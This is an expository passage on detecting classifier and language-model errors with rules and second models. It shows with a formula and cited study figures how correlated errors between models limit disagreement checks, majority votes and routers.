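Some rules should keep working better than others when the data change. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant if the error rate is higher when the condition holds, under every distribution in a given set. They suggest logical contradictions as an example. An answer of "Toyota" and "US" contains a mistake in any city, although the mistake may be in the country rather than the make. Such rules miss every error that does not produce a contradiction.

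Xi and colleagues tested their travel rules on a severe change in the data by removing walking and driving from the training data. The rules improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5% even without examples of either. When the rules were also learned from 20% of the walking and driving samples, the improvement grew to 17% or 18%, although accuracy was still only 65%.

### When the models share errors

A second model can check the base classifier's answers and supply replacements. But if the system adopts the second model's answer whenever the two disagree, its final answer is always the second model's, so the base classifier contributes nothing. A combination can do better than the second model alone only if it has some further signal about which model to trust.

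If the system instead abstains when the models disagree, it misses the errors they share. Suppose the two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the share of false claims that both accept:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 1% of false claims, so disagreement reveals 90% of each model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same 3.7%, and disagreement reveals only 63%. In the paper's tests of probes on 15 language models, a second probe revealed on average only about 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors.

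Choosing models from different families did not reliably reduce the share of false claims that both probes accepted. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because a checker that makes different mistakes may also make more of them, which raises the first term of the formula.

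Other measurements show that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others against its own answers tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

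The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that could pick a correct model for each question whenever there was one would nearly always be right.

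Finding the right model for each question is difficult. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) trained a router to choose among 15 models for each question. The models it chose answered correctly 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Three routers with more elaborate designs did no better than the best single model.

Chen also points out that if every model is wrong on a share β of questions, no system that picks one of their answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which puts the limit at about 95%, with a confidence interval from 92% to 97%. Some of those failures may come from faulty answer keys or grading mistakes, which would make every model look wrong. An earlier version of the grader had underrated one model by 26 percentage points.

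Chen proves that two groups of models can have the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations but different values of β, so those figures do not determine this limit. To find out how much a set of fallback models could help, an owner has to test them all on the same labelled questions and count the questions they all get wrong. The limit does not apply to a fallback that can produce an answer none of the models gave, such as a person or a program that calculates the result.
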